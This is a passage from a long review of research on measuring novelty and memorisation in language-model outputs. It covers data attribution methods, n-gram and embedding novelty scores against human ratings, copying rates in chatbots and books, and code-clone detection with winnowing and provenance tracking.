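A high score could also mark a relevant example whose deletion would change nothing. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) ranked fine-tuning examples by their influence on whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. They then deleted the top-ranked 2.5%, or doubled their weight, and retrained four open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. The effects were unstable, no better than those of changing random examples, and sometimes the opposite of what was predicted. Rewriting the responses in the same examples changed the behaviour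 more than rewriting random ones did. The scores therefore identified relevant examples but didn't predict the effect of deleting them, which the independence test requires. This conflicts with the retraining check by Ruis and colleagues, perhaps because the two studies tested different behaviours.

Better estimates are possible for small models if the method follows the course of training. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect of leaving an example out of a single training step, then measured the real effect by retraining. Their method accounts for AdamW, the algorithm most developers use to update parameters, whereas earlier methods assumed a simpler one. The rank correlation between estimated and real effects was 0.73 to 0.84 for GPT-2. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, it ranged from 0.28 to 0.67 and was highest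 when each training step was small. The earlier method reached at most 0.48 for GPT-2 and 0.33 for Llama.

### A thousand copies of one sentence

Even an exact leave-one-out effect can be misleading. Suppose a sentence occurs in a thousand documents and a model reproduces it word for word. Deleting one document leaves 999 copies, so the retrained model will be about as likely to write the sentence. Each document's leave-one-out effect is therefore about zero, and the copied sentence looks independent of all of them. The 100-word sequence that McCoy and colleagues' models reproduced occurred 56 times in their corpus, so it would probably look independent too.

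One remedy is to remove the copies together. The leave-group-out effect is the change in the query's loss from retraining without a whole set of examples. It can't be calculated by adding up the members' separate effects. For example, the one-parameter model trained on 2, 4, 9 and 9 predicts the mean, 6, and its loss on the query 9 is 4.5. Removing one 9 raises the loss by 3.5, but removing both raises it by 13.5, nearly twice the sum of the separate effects. Influence functions underestimate the effect even more, giving 2.25 for each 9 and 4.5 for the pair. Heo and colleagues add a term to the sum, and in six tests with small classifiers the result tracked the effects of removing groups much better than the plain sum did.

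Another remedy is the Shapley value, from game theory. A document's Shapley value is the average amount by which adding it lowers the query's loss, taken over all possible orders of adding the training documents one at a time. If the first copy of a sentence is enough to teach it, the first copy added lowers the loss by the full amount, *v*, and later copies don't lower it further. Each of *m* copies is equally likely to come first, so each has a value of *v*/*m*. Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, derive this result in a simplified model of redundant data, in which every leave-one-out effect is zero.

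| Measure | One copy of a sentence in the corpus | Each of 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | *v* | 0 |
| Shapley value | *v* | *v*/1,000 |
| Effect of removing every copy | *v* | *v* |

The result doesn't depend on the assumption that one copy is enough, which is unrealistic for a language model because it may need to see a passage many times before it can reproduce it. If the model needs ten copies, the tenth to arrive gets the whole contribution, and each copy is equally likely to be tenth. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) gives an example with a small neural network trained on eight points in clusters. Only the point that was alone in its cluster had a leave-one-out effect above zero, and the Shapley values of the others were lower in larger clusters.

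Calculating Shapley values exactly requires training a model on every subset of the data. Eight points have 256 subsets, and 40 have more than a trillion. According to *f-INE* (2025), methods based on Shapley values generally measure the value of data better than leave-one-out retraining, but the repeated training takes a lot of computation even with shortcuts.

Shapley values solve only part of the problem of measuring novelty, because they can be the same for a copied sentence and an original one. If the model copies a sentence that appears in a thousand documents, each document gets a value of *v*/1,000. Each might get the same value if the model composed the sentence after learning a little from each of a thousand different documents. Telling the two cases apart requires a text search to find the documents that contain the sentence, and then adding up their values.

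Redundancy also makes the approximate scores less accurate. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as the value a made-up function returns, so that the documents stating a fact were its only possible source. They varied how many differently worded documents stated each fact. A method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time when there was one per fact, but found fewer than 10% of the right documents when there were 50. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%, while BM25 still did well because the invented names were easy to search for.

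Part of the cause is the loss. The gradient for a token contains the factor 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that token. Once a model has learned a fact well, *p* is close to 1 and the gradient is close to zero, even at the word that states the fact. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and averaged only the ten highest token scores in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact, these changes took the simplest gradient method from finding 1% of the right documents to finding all of them.

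The change also helped on an existing benchmark of facts, where the researchers deleted the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. Accuracy fell by 8% for TRAK and 30% for EK-FAC with the standard scores, and by 40% and 46% with the new scores. The standard scores had therefore made the model's answers look less dependent on particular documents than they were.

### Different models from the same data

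Training starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same corpus produce different models. If a model trained without a document fails to write a sentence, the missing document may not be the reason, because a second model trained on the full corpus might fail too. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore treat each training run as a draw from a distribution of possible models and define influence as how removing an example changes that distribution.

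Removing a training example can change a model's predictions in several ways. In a small example where a model fit a curve to points, removing one point shifted the average prediction at a test location the most. Removing a different point shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. Which point was more influential depends on whether influence means a change in the average or in the spread. For a creative output, the natural quantity to measure is perhaps how often a model trained this way would produce it. Estimating how each suspected source affects that frequency for one story would take many training runs with the source and many without it.

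Other choices change the answer even when chance plays no part. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the exact effects of training examples in a small image classifier. The ranking of examples depended on whether they were deleted or given extra weight, and on whether the model's behaviour was measured by its loss or by its raw score for an answer. The question "Would the model have produced this without that example?" is therefore ambiguous unless one specifies what happens to the example, how the model is retrained and what counts as producing the output.

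### Whether "no influential example" can define novelty

Taken literally, the definition counts too many outputs as novel. One document is such a small part of a modern corpus that deleting it will rarely change what a model writes. Deleting one copy of a widely copied text matters even less, because the other copies remain. A model that recites a famous poem would therefore count as more original than one that paraphrases an obscure blog post.

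The definition can also be too strict. Suppose a model learns a proof technique from the only paper that describes it, then uses that technique to prove a theorem nobody had proved. Removing the paper from the training data would prevent the proof, yet the theorem is still new. The leave-one-out effect shows that the model depended on the paper, but it doesn't show whether the model copied the paper's content or learned a method from it.

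Removing groups of documents deals with the copied poem, but one then has to decide which documents belong in the group. If the group is every text in English, all English outputs depend on it. A sensible group would contain the documents that resemble the output, which have to be found by searching for similar wording or meaning. If the search finds matches, the causal test is the second stage, in which one retrains the model without any of them and checks whether it still produces the output. If it does, the output didn't depend on those documents, and the resemblance isn't evidence of copying.

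Sindlinger and colleagues ran a version of this test on facts, and the results show its limits. Their Wikipedia model got 659 of the tested facts right. They then removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both things a fact connected, along with many that mentioned only one, and retrained. The new model still got 398 of those facts right, or 60%. It may have learned them from sentences the filter missed, or picked the most likely answer from the options. By the independence test, those 398 answers did not depend on the removed sentences, even though they were facts anyone could look up in Wikipedia.

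## Whether the measures agree with one another

If the measures all track the same property, they should rank outputs in roughly the same order. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) scored the novelty of creative writing from 60 experimental conditions using n-grams, embeddings and a language model as judge. When scores were averaged by condition, the judge and the embeddings ranked the conditions almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.91). The n-gram scores agreed somewhat less with the other two (0.73 and 0.72). Agreement was weaker for individual outputs.

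Averages agree better than single scores because the errors in single scores cancel out, as they do with experts' ratings. N-gram scores also reach their maximum early. In the same study, they were already close to it for outputs the judge scored 2 or 3 out of 5, while embedding distance kept rising up to 5. N-grams can therefore separate copied text from uncopied text but not slightly new text from very new text.

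### Rare wording and creative wording

Automated measures agree with one another more easily than with human judgments. Saakyan and colleagues had 26 professional writers read 100 passages of fiction of about 400 words each. Half were the *New Yorker* passages, and two instruction-tuned OLMo models wrote the other half from one-sentence summaries of them. The researchers split each passage at its punctuation and highlighted about half of the phrases, favouring those with new n-grams. Three writers then rated whether each highlighted phrase made sense by itself, fit the passage and was novel. A phrase counted as creative only if it passed all three tests. Including a small follow-up on GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, the study collected 8,618 ratings of 2,783 phrases.

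The study measured n-gram novelty by how predictable a phrase is from the training corpus. For each word, a program finds the longest run of preceding words that occurs in the corpus and calculates how often the word follows that run. If these frequencies are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 for a three-word phrase, their product is 0.001. The phrase's score, called its perplexity, is 0.001 to the power of −1/3, which is 10. Rarer continuations give higher scores.

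The writers were more likely to judge a phrase creative if it had higher perplexity. Each standard deviation increase in log perplexity multiplied the odds by 1.96. For example, if a phrase of average perplexity had a 5% chance of being judged creative, a phrase one standard deviation higher would have a chance of about 9%. Still, in about 91% of the ratings for the top quarter of phrases by perplexity, the writers did not judge the phrase creative.

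The 91% figure looks less damning beside the base rate. Raters judged a phrase novel in only 7% of ratings, and a creative phrase also had to make sense and fit its context, so at least 93% of phrases picked at random would not have counted as creative. The comparison is rough because the 91% comes from a larger set of ratings that includes phrases the writers highlighted themselves.

The writers also agreed with one another less than the study's agreement statistic suggests. The statistic is 0.78 for novelty, on a scale that treats 50% agreement as chance, so two writers gave the same answer about 89% of the time. But two writers who each called a random 7% of phrases novel would agree 87% of the time (0.93² + 0.07²). Saakyan and colleagues chose this statistic because the usual ones are unreliable when one answer is rare. Still, no formula could predict these ratings well, and part of the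 91% reflects differences between writers rather than a fault in counting n-grams.

Perplexity and writers' judgments disagreed in both directions. About a quarter of the creative phrases had below-average perplexity. A writer praised one of these, "Even when you're here, you're not here", from a *New Yorker* story, for showing the narrator's emotional distance from his partner. Conversely, the larger OLMo model's phrase "each word spoken a thread in the slow weaving of trust" had high perplexity, but a writer objected that it mixed metaphors.

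In text from the larger OLMo model, an increase of one standard deviation in perplexity lowered the odds that a phrase fit its context by 38%. The drop was 16% for the older and smaller OLMo, and there was no detectable effect for the *New Yorker* authors. A person and a model can therefore have equal n-gram scores but differ in quality, because more of the model's unusual phrases don't fit their context. The results for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 showed the same trend but were not statistically significant, since each model wrote only five passages. For all four models, the odds that a writer would call a phrase creative were between 50% and 59% of the odds for human text.

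*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared human ratings of short stories with seven automatic scores, including the Creativity Index, which adds up L-uniqueness over a range of lengths. The index had almost no correlation with rated creativity. One explanation given in the study is that readers may see very varied wording as inconsistent. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) found that the index is sensitive to the choice of *L*, and that perplexity reflects fluency more than new ideas.

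Saakyan and colleagues tested the index on 450 comparisons in which experts chose between two imitations of a famous author, one by a trained writer and one by a language model. The experts tended to prefer the passage with the higher index. This may be because human text tends to have a higher index and the experts tended to prefer human text. If so, the result is little evidence that the index can identify the more creative of two human passages or two model passages. The number of phrases that GPT-5 marked as novel predicted the experts' choices slightly better than the index did, and adding the index to that count didn't significantly improve the prediction.

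### What scientists call novel

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison on research ideas in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They gave 26 language models the background and central puzzle of recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and asked them to propose hypotheses. Each preprint's author rated five of the hypotheses from 1 to 9 on novelty and other qualities. 5,259 scientists provided 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

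To test automatic measures, the researchers took 5,000 pairs of hypotheses in which a single scientist had rated one hypothesis as more novel than the other. A measure was right if it gave that hypothesis the higher score, so guessing would be right half the time. Scores based on n-grams, embeddings and perplexity all did about as well as guessing. Three language models that rated each hypothesis separately were right only 30% to 43% of the time, mainly because they often gave both hypotheses similar or identical scores. When asked which of the two was more novel, the models were right 53% to 61% of the time, but their answers changed when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning.

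None of these tests used a training corpus. The n-gram and embedding scores compared each hypothesis with the background and puzzle in the model's prompt. The scientists' instructions also defined novelty as adding something beyond that material, so it was fair to compare their ratings with the scores. But a hypothesis can go beyond the prompt and already be known to everyone in the field, and the scientists would have recognized it.

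Embeddings were more informative when the comparison text was something the rater already knew. Hypotheses closer to the scientist's own got lower novelty ratings, by about 0.3 points for each additional 0.1 of cosine similarity. This suggests that the choice of reference corpus caused part of the failure.

The ratings also contain a pattern that the standard scores miss. Bao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on some of the ratings and included the scientist's own hypotheses in its prompt. On pairs not used in training, a version for all fields was right about novelty 62% to 63% of the time, and a version trained only on biology was right 69% of the time in that field. For comparison, independent conference reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time.

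### Changing the corpus instead of asking people

Human ratings are a noisy standard, so Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, tested measures without them. They kept the paper the same, changed the reference corpus and checked whether the novelty score moved in the right direction. They set out three axioms, or rules that any sensible score should follow:

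- Redundancy: the score should fall as the corpus comes to contain more of the paper's content.
- Relevance: the score should rise as the corpus becomes less relevant to the paper.
- Temporality: the score should fall as the corpus moves to later years.

They applied these rules to ten systems, using 100 papers from each of ten topics in AI research. The reference corpus was usually all earlier papers on the same topic. For five of the systems, the table shows the share of papers on which each system passed each test. Guessing would give about 0.5, and an unchanged score counts as a failure.

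| Change to the reference corpus | Distance to nearest paper | Density of nearby papers | NovaScore | AI Scientist's judge | RAG-Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an exact copy of the paper | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Add a paraphrase of the paper | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| Scatter a quarter of its claims over other papers | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Use papers from a distant field | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.29 |
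| Use later papers instead of the newest earlier ones | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.17 |

The two columns after the test description are embedding measures, and semantic novelty is the distance to the nearest paper. NovaScore has a language model split a paper into claims and check whether earlier papers already support each one. The AI Scientist's judge reads search results and decides whether an idea is new. RAG-Novelty has a language model rate a paper from its title, its abstract and a summary of similar papers.

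Embeddings detect a planted copy or paraphrase almost every time, but they do poorly when each claim is in a different paper, because no single paper is then close to the one being tested. In 69% of cases, putting all the claims into one paper lowered the nearest-paper score more than scattering them did. NovaScore responded about equally to both arrangements, but it missed more than a quarter of the exact copies.

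Another system, OpenNovelty, writes an assessment that cites the earlier work. It found every exact copy, at least 96% of paraphrases and 76% to 78% of the papers whose claims were scattered, with no false alarms on 99 unaltered cases. A language model can therefore trace scattered borrowing if it works through the contributions and has to cite evidence, but the test covered only 50 papers from each of two topics. The tournament that Si and colleagues used to rank research ideas did much worse. Adding a copy of a paper to the tournament lowered the original's rank, but adding an unrelated paper lowered it by a similar amount.

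Real precedents are harder to detect than planted ones. Liu and Zhai collected 197 cases in which an ICLR reviewer had disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier paper. Adding the named paper to the corpus lowered the nearest-paper score in only 25% of cases. In the rest, another paper was already closer, so the score did not change. The named paper was typically the eighth closest, so a score based on the 20 or so nearest papers would have reflected it more than half the time. This fits Gupta and Pruthi's finding that plagiarism filters miss many borrowed ideas.

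A paper should look less novel when compared with work published after it, since later work may have absorbed its contribution, but no system reliably gave it a lower score in that comparison. The nearest-paper score was usually higher against later papers than against the whole earlier corpus, probably because vocabulary changes over time, so a paper's wording differs from that of later papers as well as earlier ones.

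Liu and Zhai also showed how a measure can match human novelty ratings without measuring novelty. They took the 100 papers rated highest and the 100 rated lowest for technical novelty from ICLR 2022 and 2023, keeping only papers on which the reviewers largely agreed. RAG-Novelty's scores correlated at 0.69 with the reviewers' ratings, while no other system got above 0.18. Among the 89 accepted papers, RAG-Novelty's correlation disappeared too.

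The result for accepted papers is weak evidence by itself. The accepted papers were almost the same set as the high-novelty group, so their novelty ratings varied too little for any score to match closely. In a more convincing test, the researchers replaced each paper's summary of similar work with the summary for a random other paper, and the correlation was still 0.68. For most papers, RAG-Novelty's score also did not fall when the corpus contained an exact copy, so it was not comparing papers with earlier work. The score probably reflected how good the title and abstract seemed, which correlates with high novelty ratings because reviewers rarely call a strong paper unoriginal.

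### Whether larger models are more novel

Whether larger models look more novel also depends on the measure. Merrill and colleagues found that mean match length rose with size in the Pythia models they tested, so the larger models looked less novel in wording. Davydov and colleagues found that the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 models were closer in meaning to their corpus than the 360-million-parameter ones, although the older SmolLM models showed no clear difference. But Padmakumar and colleagues found that larger models mostly scored higher when the measure also included quality.

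Much of this conflict comes from how novelty is defined. On children's stories, for example, the larger OLMo base model beat the smaller one because its stories were better, though they were only about as original. That makes the larger model preferable for someone who wants a good story in fresh words, but not for someone worried about copying.

Results on wording still conflict, however. Merrill et al. and Padmakumar et al. both tested the Pythia models with 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters and searched the Pile. Merrill et al. found that the larger model copied more, with a mean match of 6.2 tokens compared with 5.3 for the smaller model. Padmakumar et al. found that the larger model was slightly more original on all three tasks. In the lines of poetry, for example, 57% of its 5-grams were new, compared with 53% for the smaller model.

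The tasks probably explain the difference. Merrill and colleagues had the models write 1,000 tokens without a prompt, so the models could produce software licences and lists of libraries. Padmakumar and colleagues asked for short pieces and gave five examples of each, so the models had little opportunity to recite boilerplate. Larger models may have memorised more text but reproduce it only when the task allows. The differences between the two models on the creative tasks are also small, and chance could account for some of them.

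The evidence on meaning has a different weakness. As in the comparison of base and tuned models, the mathematics scores for the larger and smaller SmolLM2 base models cover mostly different problems, because the larger model solved nearly ten times as many. The comparison is more even for factual questions, with 233 and 192 correct answers. But the largest model Davydov and colleagues tested had only 1.7 billion parameters, and they leave open whether the pattern holds for larger models.

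### What each measure detects and misses

The table combines these comparisons with the separate tests of each measure.

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses or misjudges |
|---|---|---|
| N-gram originality | Word-for-word copying | Misses paraphrases, and counts nonsense as new |
| Originality combined with quality | New wording that is also good | Misses paraphrases, and can rise through better quality alone |
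| Distance to the nearest embedding | Copies and close paraphrases of one source | Misses ideas drawn from several sources, and precedents that are not the closest match |
| Checking claim by claim | Claims scattered over many papers | Can miss whole copies, and can treat a new combination of known claims as old |
| Language-model judge | Resemblances to work in its prompt | Changes its verdict with the wording of the question, and can mistake quality for novelty |
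| Experts looking for a precedent | Old ideas under new names | Miss precedents they don't know or have no time to find, and often disagree |
| Leave-one-out effect | Dependence on one training example | Misses text with many copies in the corpus, and counts learning a method from one source as dependence |

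## How often chat text and code repeat their sources

Developers and researchers also disagree about how often models copy when nobody is trying to make them. Aerni, Rando and colleagues note in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2025) that OpenAI has called word-for-word copying rare. But when they tested popular chatbots, they found text from the web in a large share of answers. Much of the disagreement is about how long a passage must be to count as a copy. Chatbots routinely repeat eight or nine words in a row from the web, but they seldom repeat several dozen, except in code and boilerplate.

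### Chatbot answers and web text

Aerni and colleagues count a character as reproduced if it lies in a run of at least 50 characters that occurs word for word in their reference corpus. An answer's overlap rate is the share of its characters that are reproduced. A 1,000-character answer with one matching run of 60 characters and another of 49 has an overlap rate of 6%, because the shorter run doesn't count. If the user's prompt already contained part of a match, they subtract that part.

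Because the chatbots' training data is undisclosed, the researchers instead searched 10 terabytes of web text collected up to March 2022. They call their figures a lower bound because the models also learned from newer pages and private sources. They wrote or collected 3,696 ordinary prompts for 15 tasks, such as travel blogs, tutorials and film reviews, and gave them to GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini models released in 2024. The average overlap rate ranged from about 7% for the Gemini models to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. Rates were similar in about 73,000 logged conversations between real users and older chatbots.

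The human baseline was text that people had posted after the models' training cutoffs: short stories and simple explanations from Reddit, and film reviews from IMDb. The median human text had no matching run in any of the three categories. The models' medians were as high as 7.5%. Only the GPT models had a median of zero, and only on stories. Merrill and colleagues likewise found that Pythia models repeated more 10-grams from their actual training corpus than people did.

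The average for human film reviews was over 7%, though the median was zero. Aerni and colleagues checked the 135 reviews in which at least 80% of the text matched and found that 101 were copied from older IMDb reviews and 21 from other websites. These few copied reviews raised the human average, so the gap between models and people who write their own text is probably wider than the difference in averages.

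Models copied at least three times as much in expository writing, which explains or informs, as in creative writing, and some copied close to ten times as much. Encyclopaedia entries had an average overlap of more than 27%, while half of the stories written for Reddit prompts had none.

Some of this overlap is stock phrasing that anybody might write, such as the 50-character run "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Other matching runs, such as part of an explanation of how microwaves heat food, appear on only a handful of web pages. To separate the two kinds, Aerni and colleagues asked models for news articles about events before and after the models' training cutoffs. The overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events. A model can't have memorised reports of an event that happened after its cutoff, so roughly half of the overlap for earlier events may come from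 common news phrasing or from older articles.

Long copies were much rarer. About 2.5% of answers contained a matching run of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes. In a few answers, nearly all the text came from the web, often because the model had joined long passages from several pages, with no sign to the user that it had done so.

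Telling the models not to reproduce existing text reduced average overlap from about 16% to 6% for the Llama models and by at least three percentage points for the GPT and Claude models. The models still occasionally reproduced passages of 600 to 700 characters.

### Newer models and longer passages

Nobody appears to have repeated this test on the chatbots of 2026. In the closest follow-up, Barmina and colleagues searched the full training corpora of three open base models, including OLMo 3, and counted only matching runs of at least 50 tokens, roughly 150 to 200 characters. Chance matches are usually much shorter. The researchers' own prompts did not occur in the corpora, and the runs they shared with the training text averaged 6.5 to 8 tokens and never exceeded 49.

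When the models continued everyday sentences, 0.4% to 0.9% of the outputs contained a 50-token copy. Barmina and colleagues drew ten outputs for each sentence, and 3.3% to 7.2% of the sentences led to at least one copy, so a person who asks for several versions is more likely to get a copy. When the sentences resembled the training data, 1.4% to 2.8% of outputs contained a copy.

With no prompt, 41.4% of OLMo 3's outputs contained such a run, mostly coding exercises and other code. The Pythia models had also reproduced software licences without a prompt. Few people use a model this way, so the rates for everyday sentences are better evidence about ordinary use. But those rates come from base models, and Barmina and colleagues caution that further training could raise or lower them.

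*Mimir* (2026) reports a similar check of a small open model by its developers. Across 1,000 ordinary prompts in Danish and English, they found only two matches of 50 tokens or more. The model has fewer than two billion parameters, and larger models generally memorise more, so the result may not apply to leading systems.

Two studies of newer commercial models found little copying, but they compared each output with only one text and would have missed anything copied from elsewhere. *StoryScope* (2026) paired stories by GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 with human stories and checked each pair for a shared run of 13 words. Between 0.43% and 0.63% of pairs had one, and 0.07% to 0.13% overlapped almost word for word over a longer stretch. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) gave OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Sol, the title and abstract of a published paper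 and had them write their own. The models' papers shared almost no 13-word runs with the rest of the published paper, and the longest matches were entries from standard reference lists.

### What models can reproduce from books

A model may have memorized long passages that it seldom produces unprompted, so researchers also measure how much text they can deliberately extract. In tests by Barmina and colleagues, these attempts produced 50-token copies in 9.0% to 13.6% of outputs, at least ten times the rate for everyday sentences.

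How much of a book a model has memorised depends mostly on the book and the model. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) covers 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. Most of the models had memorised little of some books and a great deal of others. The 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 appeared to have memorised most of several books and all of a few.

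*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a book four commercial systems reproduced in long, nearly word-for-word passages. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the share was 95.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% for Grok 3 and 4.0% for GPT-4.1. The settings differed between systems, so these figures can't be used to rank the models.

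Most of the other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. The books tested were mainly ones that earlier work had found to be heavily memorised, so less text could probably be recovered from an average book. Still, the results show that a low copying rate in everyday use doesn't mean that the text is absent from the model.

### Four kinds of code clone

Models are more prone to copying code than prose. Aerni and colleagues identified the longest passage from each of nine models that they could trace to the web. Six of the nine passages contained code, although none of their prompts was explicitly a programming task. Programmers usually adapt the code they copy, so researchers sort copies, or clones, into four types. The examples in the table start from `for p in prices: total += p`, which adds up a list of prices.

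| Type | What may differ from the original | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1, exact | Spacing, comments and layout | `for p in prices: total += p  # add up` |
| 2, renamed | Also the names of variables and functions, and fixed values | `for x in costs: s += x` |
| 3, near miss | Also some statements, which the copier may add, delete or change | `for p in prices: total += p * 1.2` |
| 4, semantic | All of the syntax, as long as the code does the same job | `total += sum(prices)` |

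A match doesn't prove copying, because programming languages offer only a few sensible ways to do many common jobs. Thousands of people have written similar loops without seeing each other's work. Longer matches can also be independent, such as when programmers use a popular library the way its manual recommends or list the letters of the Greek alphabet. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's public code, compares such cases to saying "I'm taking out the trash", which many people have said without quoting anyone.

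### Copilot and other coding assistants

The best-known figures on copied code come from GitHub's Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. During an internal trial before its release, GitHub (2021) searched 453,780 Python suggestions for overlap with the training data. A match had to be at least 60 "words" long, or about six average lines of code, counting each punctuation mark as a word. Code the user had already typed counted towards this length.

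The search flagged 473 suggestions, about 0.1%. Removing near-repeats of the same suggestion left 185. A GitHub researcher then sorted these by hand and set aside 144 that were repetitive sequences, standard lists or obvious ways of doing something. GitHub called the remaining 41 recitations, or one for roughly every 11,000 suggestions and every ten weeks of one person's use. Another person might have sorted the suggestions differently, but helpers who checked the labels were unsure about fewer than 10% of them.

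Copilot mostly recited widely duplicated code. All 41 passages occurred in at least ten files, and 35 occurred in more than a hundred. In one empty file, Copilot suggested the GNU General Public License, which appeared more than 700,000 times in its training data. Recitations also tended to come near the start of a file, where the model had little specific context.

Later figures are higher, but they measure different things. GitHub (2023) reported that under 1% of suggestions matched public code, and its current documentation gives the same figure. The company now checks each suggestion and the code around it against public code in stretches of about 150 characters. This test is looser than the 60-word rule, and GitHub doesn't remove common idioms by hand. GitHub also found that matches almost never occurred inside an existing application and were far more common in empty files.

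The rate measured for suggestions in an editor may understate how often newer tools that write whole programs copy code, because copying is more common in empty files and an agent that starts a project from scratch has only empty files to fill. Copilot's coding agent, which works through a task by itself, marks matching code in its log with a link to the original but does not block it, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026).

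Outside researchers who count renamed copies find much higher rates. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Code Clones from Commercial AI Code Generators*, tested three commercial tools and found combined rates of Type 1 (exact) and Type 2 (renamed) clones of up to 7.5%. *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with a small model trained on two million Java methods. About 10% of its predictions were Type 1 clones of its training data and about 80% were Type 2. The rate fell sharply for more complex predictions, which suggests that many of the clones were short, ordinary code that can match by chance.

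### Comparing fingerprints

Searching for renamed copies calls for a method that tolerates small changes. Teachers have long faced this problem with programming homework, and many use a service called MOSS to detect plagiarism. Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken explained the method behind it in *Winnowing* (2003), using the string "A do run run run, a do run run". It has four steps:

1. Remove the spaces, punctuation and capitals, which leaves the 21 letters adorunrunrunadorunrun.
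2. List every run of five letters: adoru, dorun, orunr and so on, 17 in all.
3. Convert each run into a number with a hash function, which always gives the same number for the same letters. In their example, the first six runs become 77, 74, 42, 17, 98 and 50. The next two runs have already occurred, so they become 17 and 98 again. Four new runs become 8, 88, 67 and 39, and the last five runs are the same as the first five.
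4. Slide a window four numbers wide along this list and keep the smallest number in each window. If there is a tie, keep the one furthest to the right.

The first window holds 77, 74, 42 and 17, so the program keeps the 17, the smallest number. It is also the smallest in the next two windows, but the program records it only once. The fourth window holds 17, 98, 50 and 17, and under the tie rule the program picks the later 17 as the second fingerprint. The sixth window includes an 8, which becomes the third. The program reduces the full sequence of 17 numbers to five fingerprints: 17, 17, 8, 39 and 17.

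Two documents that share a run of eight letters always share a fingerprint. Eight letters contain four overlapping runs of five, which fill one window. The program picks a number from that window based only on the window's contents, so it picks the same number in both documents. It never detects matches shorter than five letters. For real documents, users set this minimum long enough to exclude common words and idioms.

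The program can then score how similar two documents are by dividing the number of fingerprints they share by the number that occur in either. If one has the fingerprints 8, 17 and 39 and the other has 8, 17 and 50, they share two out of four, for a score of 0.5. Changing one letter affects at most five of the five-letter runs, so most fingerprints elsewhere in the document stay the same. For software, Schleimer and colleagues also suggest replacing every variable name with the letter V before fingerprinting, which turns many copies with renamed variables into exact copies.

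### Tracing renamed code to its source

Winnowing takes longer as the collection grows, which makes it impractical for training corpora with billions of files. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, address this with a two-stage system called HybridSourceTracker. They trained an embedding model to place a fragment of code close to the complete snippet it came from. This model first picks the 100 snippets most similar to the code being checked, and winnowing then reranks them by the fingerprints they share with that code. Davydov and colleagues used a similar two-stage method for prose.

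To test the system, Gurioli and colleagues cut fragments from snippets in an open collection of code used to train the model StarCoder2. In about half of the fragments, they replaced some repeated names with random strings. Each method then had to find the original among 100,000 snippets. They scored the methods by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 if the right snippet comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and 0 if it's missing, then averages the results. The table shows this score as a percentage.

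| Fragment length | Exact matching (OLMoTrace) | Winnowing | Embedding search | HybridSourceTracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 26.1 | 20.4 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| 30 tokens | 39.2 | 68.3 | 53.8 | 68.9 |
| 60 tokens | 44.3 | 84.2 | 81.2 | 89.6 |
| 480 tokens | 67.3 | 97.8 | 98.8 | 99.3 |

On code fragments of 30 tokens, or about four lines, HybridSourceTracker did about as well as Winnowing, and on fragments of 60 tokens it did better. No method could reliably trace a fragment of seven tokens, because so many programs contain the same few symbols.

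OLMoTrace, which uses a suffix array to find exact matches, did best on the shortest fragments and worst on the longer ones. Each renamed variable breaks a match in two. A 7-token fragment has about two names on average and often goes unchanged, whereas a 60-token fragment has about 16. When `for p in prices: total += p` becomes `for x in costs: s += x`, the longest pieces left intact are a symbol or two, such as `+=`, which are very common in code. The search then returns many files that share some short piece, and the true source no longer comes first.

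The comparison is slightly unfair to OLMoTrace, because its scores cover only renamed fragments, while the other columns mix renamed and unchanged ones. This can't explain a 45-point gap at 60 tokens, since HybridSourceTracker's average score fell by only four points when the researchers raised the chance of replacing a name from 10% to 60%.

A more serious limitation is that every fragment in the test had a source in the collection. Code written by a model may have no source there, but the system would still return the 100 nearest snippets. Gurioli and colleagues therefore present the results as candidate sources, not as proof that the model memorised anything. The test also included no model-written code. A model adapting code to a project would probably rename more of it, and more systematically, than their random replacements did.

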